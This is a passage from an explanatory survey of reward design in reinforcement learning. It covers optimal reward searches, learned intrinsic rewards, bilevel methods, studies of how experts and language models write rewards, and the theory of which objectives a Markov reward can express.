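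In Hungry-Thirsty, this search took over 100 lifetimes and a matter of minutes, and the reward it found did almost as well as the best one from the exhaustive search. In Boxes, 30 lifetimes produced a reward with a total fitness of 13,833 in tests, against 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search. With the new reward, learners ate sooner in some arrangements of the boxes but failed to learn in others, and the gains outweighed the losses in total fitness.

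Dabney and Barto also ran into three problems. Their searches got caught in local optima, more often as the environments became more complex. Gradients passed back through thousands of steps tended to explode or vanish. And a lifetime in which the learner never ate gave no gradient, so they changed the reward partly at random and tried again. An evolutionary search also gets no guidance from such a lifetime, but it can continue with other candidates.

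### Weak and strong mitigation

Even a cheap outer search uses computation that the learner could have spent on planning further ahead. Bratman and colleagues therefore separate two claims. *Weak mitigation* means only that a better reward than the objective exists for a given learner:

V(R*) > V(R_O)

*Strong mitigation* takes into account the resources used to find that reward. For a given budget B, such as 10 milliseconds of processor time per decision, it holds if the best learner that uses part of B to find a reward gives the designer a higher expected objective return than the best conventional learner, which uses all of B to pursue the objective. Whether it holds can depend on the budget.

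Weak mitigation can be useful even without strong mitigation. Bratman and colleagues note that a search that takes a lot of computation may be worthwhile if the designer uses the resulting reward for a long time, as in the corridor example.

Their architecture for strong mitigation, *nested optimal reward and control*, puts both searches inside the learner. One component, the critic, picks a reward function, and another, the actor, plans with that function and chooses an action. The critic receives the objective reward and learns which reward functions serve it.

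If there are only a few candidate rewards, the critic has a *bandit problem*, which is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. However, the actor's performance just after a switch partly reflects where the previous reward left it. An algorithm called AtEase therefore keeps each candidate in place for a while before evaluating it. Bratman and colleagues show that, with high probability, a critic using this algorithm comes close to the performance of the best candidate if the actor's average performance settles down in a finite time under each reward. For a continuous range of rewards, PGRD can serve as the critic.

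The first comparison used a small foraging grid, planning depths from 3 to 11 and lives of 20,000 steps. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner that also searched for a reward beat a deeper one with the objective. Above that, the deeper planner won, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally. In three larger environments the planners used random simulations, and the results depended on whether the planner had a model from the start:

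| Environment | Planner given a model | Planner learned its model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging with pits | Nested search better below about 8 ms | Better at every setting tested |
| Foraging with dark rooms | Better below about 2 ms, with a wrong model | Better at every setting tested |
| Taxi | Better below about 4 ms | Did not do well |

*When nested search outperformed the conventional planner, by processor time per decision. The taxi row is for a critic that chose rewards according to the state.*

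In the taxi environment, the learner collects a passenger and drives to a destination. No single reward on the list helped much over the whole trip, and the AtEase critic, which looked for one, performed poorly. A critic that used Q-learning to pick a different reward in each state did well by setting nearby subgoals for the actor, but it failed when the actor learned a model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the actor responded to the same reward differently as its model changed, which misled the critic.

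Othello is the most convincing case because the game is large and nobody designed it to suit the method. As in Sorg's Othello experiment, the reward had one weight per square, and PGRD adjusted the weights over 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. At the deepest setting, adjusting the weights nearly doubled the time per move. The nested learner still scored higher than a conventional learner given the same time per move. Its search was shallower and used fewer simulations, but with a good reward it chose better moves than a more thorough search that used the objective.

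But the budget covered only processor time per decision. The nested learner could use thousands of games to improve its reward, whereas the conventional planner did not improve with play. A comparison with a method that used those games to learn to evaluate positions would have been a stronger test. The experiment supports reward search when time per move is short and there are plenty of games to learn from. It is weaker evidence for reward search on a robot that can run only a few trials.

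### Rewards learned alongside the policy

PGRD needs a planner, but most large learners of the following decade stored their policy directly in a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, and improved it by policy gradient. This method adjusts the numbers so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) gave such a learner a second network that produces an additional reward. They call this reward intrinsic, although the network may reward anything that helps.

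Let θ now stand for the numbers in the policy network and η for those in the reward network. The policy takes a step that raises the sum of the objective and the additional reward, which gives new numbers θ′. The reward network then changes in the direction

∇_η J(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

where J is the objective return alone. The second factor gives the effect that a different reward would have had on the policy's last step. The first gives the effect of that change in the policy on the objective return. Estimating the first factor properly would take a new run with the new policy. To save experience, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old run and give more weight to actions that the new policy makes more likely.

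The researchers added the reward network to a standard learner on 15 Atari video games, with 50 million steps per run. This improved the learner's performance on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine. But they tried 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while the standard learner kept its default settings, so some of the smaller gains may come from having more attempts.

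Their tests on simulated walking and running robots are more careful, because the settings stayed the same across all five tasks. The robots received the objective reward in batches every 20 steps, which made it harder to connect to particular movements. Learning an additional reward significantly improved performance on four tasks and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. With only the learned reward, the learner did about as well as with both rewards on three tasks, better on one and worse on one, so the learned reward evidently captured much of what the objective required.

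The method evaluates a reward only by the policy's next update. If a reward makes the learner explore now and score higher a thousand updates later, the method doesn't count that improvement.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to the original setting, in which a reward passes from one lifetime to the next. Each learner starts with a random policy, faces a new task from the same family, and inherits only the reward network. This network takes the learner's whole history as input and is trained to maximise the objective return over the learner's lifetime.

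Following the gradient through a whole life is impractical, since a life can include thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues follow it through five updates and train another network to estimate the objective return from the rest of the life. With this estimate, updates to the reward network can account for exploration whose benefits come much later.

In one task, the rewards of three objects are fixed within a life but differ between lives. Object B is always bad, while A and C might be good. The learned reward made the learner avoid B, try A and C in its first few attempts, and then return to whichever was better. In another version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object the learner currently preferred. This made the learner's choices more random, and it adapted quickly after each swap. A designer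 would have needed to know the swap schedule to write such a reward by hand.

A separate test reversed the movement controls. The learned reward still worked, because it depended on where the learner went, not on which control it used. Policies trained in advance on the same tasks transferred poorly to the reversed controls. With the original controls, one such method, RL², outperformed the learned reward, because its learners started out able to move around, while learners given the reward still had to learn how. The learned reward also worked for Q-learners, although it had been trained with a different kind of learner.

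In their outer search, Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. In a task where the learner looks for a hidden goal in four rooms, each update used five stretches of eight steps per lifetime, for a total of about 512 million steps. A full life in those rooms lasts at most 20,000 steps, so the search used the equivalent of more than 25,000 lives. That can be worthwhile for a designer who will train many learners on similar tasks, but hardly for one who needs a single learner.

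### Learning the update rule instead

Learning a reward changes what the learning algorithm optimizes but leaves the algorithm itself unchanged. Researchers can also use machine learning to find the *update rule*, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the policy, as Google DeepMind did in its 2025 work on discovered reinforcement-learning algorithms.

A basic policy-gradient learner shows most clearly how choosing a reward differs from learning an update rule. Whatever the reward, each update makes the actions the learner took more or less likely, in proportion to the return that followed. The reward can change the size and sign of each adjustment, while a learned rule can replace the whole calculation, for example by directly setting the probability of an untried action.

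Zheng and colleagues count their method as a way of learning an update rule, since the reward is part of the update. It learns only that part, but any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use a reward, which is why their learned reward could be transferred from one kind of learner to another. A learned update rule, by contrast, has to fit the internal design of the learner that uses it. But a general rule could help with tasks that have nothing in common except that they need learning, whereas a reward that makes a learner fetch a key is useful only in tasks where keys matter.

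### Bilevel methods

Recent work often describes the two searches as *bilevel optimisation*, in which the score of an outer problem depends on the solution to an inner one. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), the inner problem is to find the policy parameters θ*(x) that maximise return under a reward with parameters x, plus a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random. The outer problem is to choose x so that the resulting policy scores well on a separate objective. The *hypergradient* is the derivative of that outer score with respect to x, including the effect of x on the policy. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) applies the bilevel view to learning a reward from data.

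This formulation resembles the optimal reward problem, but it scores the reward at the inner optimum, while the optimal reward problem concerns learners that fall short of it. If the inner search always succeeded and the outer score were the ordinary objective return, no reward would serve the designer better than the objective itself. The bonus for randomness creates a small exception, because multiplying the objective by ten makes the bonus matter less and brings the policy closer to the best one. Otherwise, a bilevel search is useful mainly when the outer score measures something other than the learner's own return, or when the learner belongs to someone else.

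In practice, the inner search does not always find the best policy, because its objective is not concave and a learner that climbs towards higher return can stop at a local optimum. The outer search then computes its gradient at the wrong policy.

An outer search that has no access to the learner's internals may also misestimate the learner's reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) estimates this reward from the learner's behaviour and differentiates through the estimate. But rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping produce the same behaviour, so the estimate may contain shaping that isn't in the true reward. This shaping is harmless until the environment's dynamics change, when it can distort the predicted behaviour. In a small test where the learner's true reward was 0 everywhere, a method that relied on a single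 estimated reward missed the best outcome for this reason. The paper's method removed the shaping and drove the estimate to 0.

Other methods save effort by starting from what the designer already knows. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several. In 2020, Hu and colleagues kept the designer's extra reward and learned only how much weight to give it in each situation, so that the learner could ignore it where it was unhelpful. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues extended this to learning a reward that combines the designer's rules of thumb with the objective. The review notes that differentiating through the learning process, even approximately, still adds another level of optimisation.

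A method from 2024 assigns the outer search to a second learner, which observes the first, gives it frequent rewards, and uses reinforcement learning to find which rewards lead to a higher objective return. It resembles Bratman and colleagues' critic and has the same problem the critic had in the taxi environment. The first learner keeps changing, so a reward that helped it earlier may stop helping.

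## How well do people and language models write rewards?

Most designers still do the outer search by hand. They write a reward, train a learner with it, watch the result and edit the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Since then, researchers have handed much of this work to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write code.

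### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues tested how well trial and error works by giving a version of Hungry-Thirsty to 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings so that the learner would spend as many steps as possible not hungry. They received $40, plus $10 if their learner finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with the 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

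Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it fed the learner as often as the best policy under the objective did. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the experts wrote a reward that passed. When the two were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so the other 53% wrote a reward that didn't describe the task correctly in every layout.

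One expert's reward gave −1 when the learner was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither. With these values, a learner can collect more reward by staying at the water than by going to eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. If food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the small grid, a learner that walks to the food, eats once and walks back thirsty collects 9 × 0.3 + 1 − 9 = −5.3 over 19 steps, ignoring discounting. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking for those 19 steps, it collects 19 × 0.3 = 5.7.

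Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Nearly all the experts (97%) also rewarded something besides eating, although every available algorithm could learn from the objective alone.

The test is stricter than the optimal reward problem requires. It counts rewards as faulty if they would mislead a perfect learner, but some of those rewards, like the cell numbers in the corridor, can still help a limited learner.

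### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Experts also settled on rewards that worked poorly with other algorithms, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. For the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice passed the easier test, they retrained learners on all of those rewards with three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), the expert had discarded a reward that did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One discarded reward kept a learner fed for about 138,000 steps over 5,000 runs, compared with about 1,000 steps for the reward that replaced it.

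This figure probably overstates the experts' mistakes. The retest did not account for the algorithm each expert had chosen, so a final reward that suited that algorithm could count as overfit.

A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that how well a reward works depends on the learner. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learners performed with them, then changed only the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

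This is to be expected, because the optimal reward problem defines the best reward for a particular learner. This dependence on the learner causes trouble when researchers compare algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another as a setting of the learner. Bratman and colleagues called these two roles evaluation and guidance.

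### Rewards for driving

The experts in the grid at least knew the objective. Designers of self-driving cars have to decide how to weigh progress, collisions, comfort, the law and the interests of other road users. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and developed eight checks for their rewards:

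| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no good argument that this is harmless |
| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the reward ranks it lower |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours risks that people would reject |
| Loopholes | Learners repeatedly behave badly in a way the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about |
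| Redundancy | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward to improve the learner's results |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a run |

*Failing one of the first four checks means the reward has a fault. The last four are warnings.*

On each of the first three checks, most of the rewards tested failed, and often all of them did. At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

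The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the car crashes with probability p, the expected return from driving is 10(1 − p) − 50p, which is 0 when p is 1/6. A car that crashes on one drive in seven therefore has a higher expected return than a parked one. The designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10 million to lower the break-even point to one crash in a million drives.

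### Measuring agreement with a person

Muslimani and colleagues propose a number for how well a reward agrees with someone's preferences, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of behaviours, such as two drives, and the designer checks which of each pair has the higher expected return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ]

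P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The driving example can be extended with a fourth behaviour, a car that crashes on one drive in ten. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather leave the car parked ranks one of the six pairs differently from the reward, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 200, the risky car's expected return falls to 9 − 20 = −11 and the coefficient rises to 1.

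The designer can compute this without training a learner or knowing the true objective. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it if the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose among rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, with and without the coefficient. When they had the coefficient, they chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often and reported a mental workload 1.5 times lower, and 82% preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the group was small, and the participants selected rewards, which is easier than writing them.

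The coefficient also doesn't account for the learner. The best reward for Sorg's short-lived worm eater ranked worms above fish, so it would score badly against the designer's preferences, even though it served the designer better than using the objective as the reward. The coefficient therefore works well for checking the reward a designer uses for evaluation but poorly for choosing one to guide the learner.

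### How a language model writes a reward

Most work on rewards written by language models starts from Eureka (Ma et al., 2023). Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and the model writes a batch of rewards as short programs. Eureka trains a policy with each reward, scores the policies on the task and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. It then sends the model that score and a summary of how the value of each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch of variations on that reward.

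*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows one round of this loop for a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards. After a million training steps with each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. The best reward had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it, and the model revised these terms in the next round.

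Eureka originally ran five rounds of 16 rewards and trained a policy on each, for a total of 80 policies. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on most of the tasks it was tested on. The comparison was uneven, because Eureka could try dozens of rewards and keep the best, while the human reward was the one supplied with the task.

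Eureka and its successors address the optimal reward problem with a new outer search that uses the task score as its fitness function. This search closely resembles Niekum's genetic programming, except that a language model edits the programs using its knowledge of the task, while Niekum's search varied them without such knowledge. Bird's-Eye View traces the optimal reward problem to Singh, Lewis and Barto and includes a simplified version of their exhaustive search in the same software.

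The newer systems usually score only the trained policy, while Singh and colleagues measured fitness over the learner's whole life. The newer systems can therefore select a reward that leads to many crashes early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator.

### Letting the model define success

Eureka needs a person to supply the fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls removed this requirement in LEARN-Opt, where a language model writes both the rewards and the fitness function from a plain-language description of the system and the task. The model first proposes how to measure success, then turns that proposal into a program that ranks the trained policies. LEARN-Opt builds three such programs and selects the winning reward by majority vote among them.

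Cardenoso and Caarls tested it on five simulated tasks with gpt-4.1-nano, a small language model. They ran ten complete searches per task, each with five rounds of eight rewards, so each method needed about 400 training runs per task. They then retrained a policy with each final reward, using four new random seeds, and scored the results with measures they had chosen themselves.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, best and average | LEARN-Opt, best and average | LEARN-Opt with human score, best and average |
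|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52, 5.02 | 3.40, 5.59 | 3.38, 6.88 |
| Hover a drone (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34, 0.54 | 0.39, 0.75 | 0.37, 0.46 |
| Run on four legs (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82, 5.55 | 8.07, 5.30 | 7.49, 7.01 |
| Run on two legs (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90, 3.99 | 5.42, 4.46 | 5.14, 4.53 |
| Open a cabinet (share of steps open) | 0.36 | 0.26, 0.07 | 0.52, 0.15 | 0.54, 0.16 |

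*Best and average of ten searches. The default reward is the one supplied with the simulator.*

The best LEARN-Opt reward and the best Eureka reward each beat the simulator's default reward on four of the five tasks, though some margins were within the noise. The average search did worse than the default on every task with either method. Someone who ran just one search would usually have done better to keep the default.

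Running ten searches helps only if the designer can tell which one succeeded. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best search using their own measures, such as speed and distance, which a user relying entirely on LEARN-Opt wouldn't have. The last column of the table shows the results when they also used those measures inside the search. In the four-legged task, the average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The average also improved for the drone but got worse for the pole.

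### Reusing the parts of a reward

Language models usually write rewards as weighted sums of parts, and a new draft can lose a part that worked. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parts in a pool that carries over between rounds. In each round, the model can add, delete, modify or rewrite parts, and the system assembles rewards from the highest-rated ones. A part's rating combines the model's assessment of it with how closely its value tracked the learner's performance during training. If every new reward in a round does much worse than the best so far, the system restores the previous pool.

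Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and a newer method, RF-Agent, on 17 simulated robot tasks, giving each method about 80 training runs per task. Each run was shorter than the one that trains a final policy, but MLREF's search used about as much training as 12 final policies.

MLREF had the highest average score in both groups of tasks, by 25.2% in the locomotion group and 6.6% in the manipulation group. But Eureka had the best result on eight of the 17 individual tasks, compared with six for MLREF and three for RF-Agent. Without the Kettle task, where MLREF scored 0.90 and Eureka 0.44, their manipulation averages would have been about equal. Results also varied a lot between training runs with the same reward. On the Shadow Hand task, MLREF's five final runs averaged 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69.

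Liu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. The system kept 73% of its performance on average without the pool, and 41% when the older GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its language model. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than the pool, but the test covered only three tasks.

### Which refinements help?

Each of these systems used its own tasks, models and training budget, so their published gains are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View* rebuilt 14 methods in one framework and ran six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines them, did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart.

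The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, such as including advice on reward writing in the prompt. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model summarised feedback and keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training instead of the final version.

With the total fixed at 16 rewards, writing them all at once or over several rounds of revision made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, which were harder, writing them all at once did worst, so feedback was useful where the first attempts had not already solved the task.

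The later rewards did not get closer to the ones human designers wrote for the same benchmarks, and closeness to those rewards did not predict which policies would score well. This fits the optimal reward problem, where a reward is judged only by the behaviour it leads to.

The searches still take a lot of computation. For simulated humanoid robots, the reported totals imply about 24 hours per search on a high-end graphics processor. One method, CARD, used about a tenth as many training steps as the others. It performed worse, but by less than the reduction in training would suggest.

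### When the model also writes the score

An outer search can find only what its score measures, even if a person wrote the score. Two of the 21 tasks ask a humanoid robot to walk and to crawl, and the benchmark's own reward is based on posture and forward speed. The researchers watched 67 clips of the trained robots. Nine had earned at least 75% of the full score, but the researchers judged all nine unnatural. They then programmed one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both scored about as well. A learner that exploits a score in this way is *reward hacking*, which a later section covers.

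If a language model writes both the reward and the score, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose a model treats being near the goal as a sign of progress in the corridor. It proposes the cell numbers as the reward and the number of steps that end in cell 2 or 3 as the score. The learner looks three steps ahead. With the objective as its reward, it goes straight to cell 3 and scores 2. With the cell numbers as its reward, it goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and scores 25 over 50 steps. The search therefore picks the cell numbers and reports a large improvement, even though the learner never finishes.

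The chosen reward is the best one by the model's score, so the guarantee for optimal rewards still holds here, but for the wrong objective. LEARN-Opt lets several scoring programs vote, which can cancel random errors in individual programs but not a mistake that most of them share.

Scores from a model can still be useful. In a method called RDA, a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, uses still frames of each trained policy to rate how well the policy completed the task. *A Bird's-Eye View* tried 24 variations of RDA and combined the best into an improved method, ERA-U, which outranked all six published methods without using the benchmark's score during a search. An otherwise identical version that used the benchmark's reward in place of the model's ratings ranked first overall, and ERA-U ranked second. However, the paper did use a human-made score to design ERA-U,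 because it decided which variations to keep by measuring task success on four tasks.

The model's ratings were least accurate for the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring policies, nearly twice as much as for weaker ones. Human ratings were off by about 0.23 at every level. A search that relies on the model's ratings therefore gets less guidance as its policies improve.

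Some outcomes are hard to see. Human ratings of how well a robot had completed its task agreed closely with the benchmark on simple arm movements (a rank correlation of 0.78) but only weakly on tasks such as feeding or scratching a patient (0.36). In one clip, a robot that scored well by the benchmark's reward scratched a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. These figures are rough because only two people rated the clips, and both had co-written the study.

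The researchers suggest giving the judging model measurements such as speed and contact force along with the images. Some of their camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered. The model rated those clips anyway, and no one noticed the problem until people watched them.

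## Can every objective be written as a reward?

A search for a good reward needs a score to compare the candidates. In most of the experiments so far, that score was itself a sum of rewards, such as the number of worms a bird ate. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives. If he is right, designers lose nothing by scoring candidates this way.

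The formal definition of the optimal reward problem doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because it allows any score U of a history. The designer relies on the hypothesis when writing the objective as a reward function R_O and summing R_O along the history. If no reward function expresses what the designer wants, that sum measures something else, and the guarantee for optimal rewards no longer applies.

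### Alice's task and Bob's reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis with an imaginary designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice has a task in mind but can convey it to Bob only through reward. Her reward must be *Markov*, meaning it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

A task could simply be a goal to reach as quickly as possible. But in a grid with a goal and a fire, that description doesn't tell us whether standing still is better than walking into the fire. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice specify her task in three more detailed ways:

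- *A set of acceptable policies.* All acceptable policies must have the same expected return from the starting state, and every other policy must have a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies can have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
- *An ordering of policies.* Alice ranks some or all of the policies, and their expected returns must follow her ranking.
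- *An ordering of trajectories.* A trajectory is one particular run of states and actions. Alice might favour runs that reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or a subgoal in under 20.

For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there are cases no Markov reward can express. They don't prove that every environment contains such a case. With only one state, for example, Alice can make any set of actions optimal by giving those actions a reward of 1 and the rest 0. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem informally as if it held in every finite environment, which is too strong.

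### Two rooms and two colours

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between room A and room B, turning the light red or blue on each visit. Alice wants the two rooms lit in different colours and doesn't mind which is which. The state is the room the robot is in, so a policy that never acts at random picks one colour for each room. With room A's colour first, the four such policies are red-blue, blue-red, red-red and blue-blue, and only the first two are acceptable.

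This is a version of the simplest counterexample in the 2021 paper. No Markov reward can make red-blue and blue-red the only optimal policies, because a learner can choose optimal actions one state at a time. Under any Markov reward, the Bellman equation gives each room a single best value. A colour is optimal in a room if its reward plus the discounted best value of the next room equals that value, whatever colour the robot picks in the other room. If red-blue is optimal, then red is optimal in A and blue is optimal in B. If blue-red is also optimal, then both colours are optimal in both rooms, so red-red and blue-blue are optimal too.

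The looser version fails as well. Red-blue differs from blue-blue only in room A, so it can do better only if red earns more than blue there. Blue-red also differs from red-red only in room A, so it can do better only if blue earns more than red there, and no Markov reward can meet both conditions.

Alice can still get what she wants from the robot by giving it a reward of 1 for red in A and 1 for blue in B. It will then learn red-blue, which is acceptable. But this reward would be a poor way to judge robots, because one that learned blue-red would score 0 despite doing what she asked. Abel and colleagues study how reward defines a task and leave its effect on learning for later work. Their theorem is therefore a stronger objection to using a Markov reward for evaluation than to using one for guidance.

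### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice can check whether a Markov reward expresses her task. For each policy, she calculates how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. She multiplies each of these amounts by the reward for that state and action, and the sum is the policy's expected return. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. *Linear programming*, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, either finds rewards that meet all the requirements or proves that none exist.

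Alice needs to compare a set of acceptable policies only with its neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. If the starting policy is unacceptable, the series has to pass through one of these neighbours. So if the acceptable policies beat all the neighbours, they beat every other unacceptable policy too.

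The test runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input can be huge. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, so a complete ranking would list more than a million. The method also works only if Alice can use any number as a reward. If she is limited to a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard.

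The designer must also know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

To see how often tasks fail the test, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So failures also occur outside specially built examples. But designers don't choose their objectives at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real objectives would fail.

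### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They started from preferences over histories instead of policies. Since chance affects what happens, the designer compares *prospects*, which are probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward can represent the designer's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

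| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two prospects, if only to call them equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average risk |
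| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first and using comfort only to break ties |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can weaken a preference between two futures but cannot reverse it | Wanting different colours in the two rooms |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Preferences satisfy them exactly when there is some score u of histories, called a utility function, whose expected value ranks the prospects correctly. The fifth axiom makes this score behave like a return. For any first step t and prospects A and B,

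u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

Here t·A means step t followed by prospect A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. If B is the empty history, which has a utility of 0, this becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A)

The utility of a history is therefore a reward, u(t), for its first step plus the discounted utility of everything that follows. The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers more than the fixed γ used so far. It also covers a designer who observes more than the learner, as long as the designer computes the reward and sends it to the learner.

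Alice's preferences about the lights break the fifth axiom. She prefers blue in room B after red in room A, but red in room B after blue in room A. The color in room A reverses her preference in room B, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do.

### Should an objective obey the axioms?

Designers often have objectives that violate independence. Suppose a fast delivery earns 1 and lowers a safety balance by 1, while a slow delivery earns nothing and raises the balance by 1. The designer wants the highest earnings with an average balance of at least 0. Choosing by coin toss earns 0.5 per delivery on average and keeps the average balance at 0, so it beats always delivering fast, which violates the limit.

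If the company replaces half the deliveries under each plan with slow ones, the coin-toss plan earns 0.25 with a balance of 0.5, and the fast plan earns 0.5 with a balance of 0. Both are within the limit, and the fast plan is now better even though both plans changed in the same way. Bowling and colleagues use an example with these numbers to show that limits on averages can break the axiom. The reversal seems reasonable for a company with a fixed risk budget, since the slow deliveries free up some of that budget.

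Other objectives look worse under this test. Suppose a designer dislikes risk and scores a prospect by its average return minus three times its variance. A certain return of 0 scores 0. A fair coin toss between 0 and 1 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. The designer would turn down a chance of winning 1 with no risk of loss. I think the conflict with the axiom here reveals a fault in the objective, and the designer should change the objective.

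Giving up continuity has milder consequences. If safety comes first and comfort only breaks ties, no gain in comfort makes up for even a tiny chance of a crash, so no single number can combine the two. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, represent such preferences with a list of rewards in order of priority. They show that, unlike optimal policies under limits on averages, optimal policies for these lists keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for a single reward.

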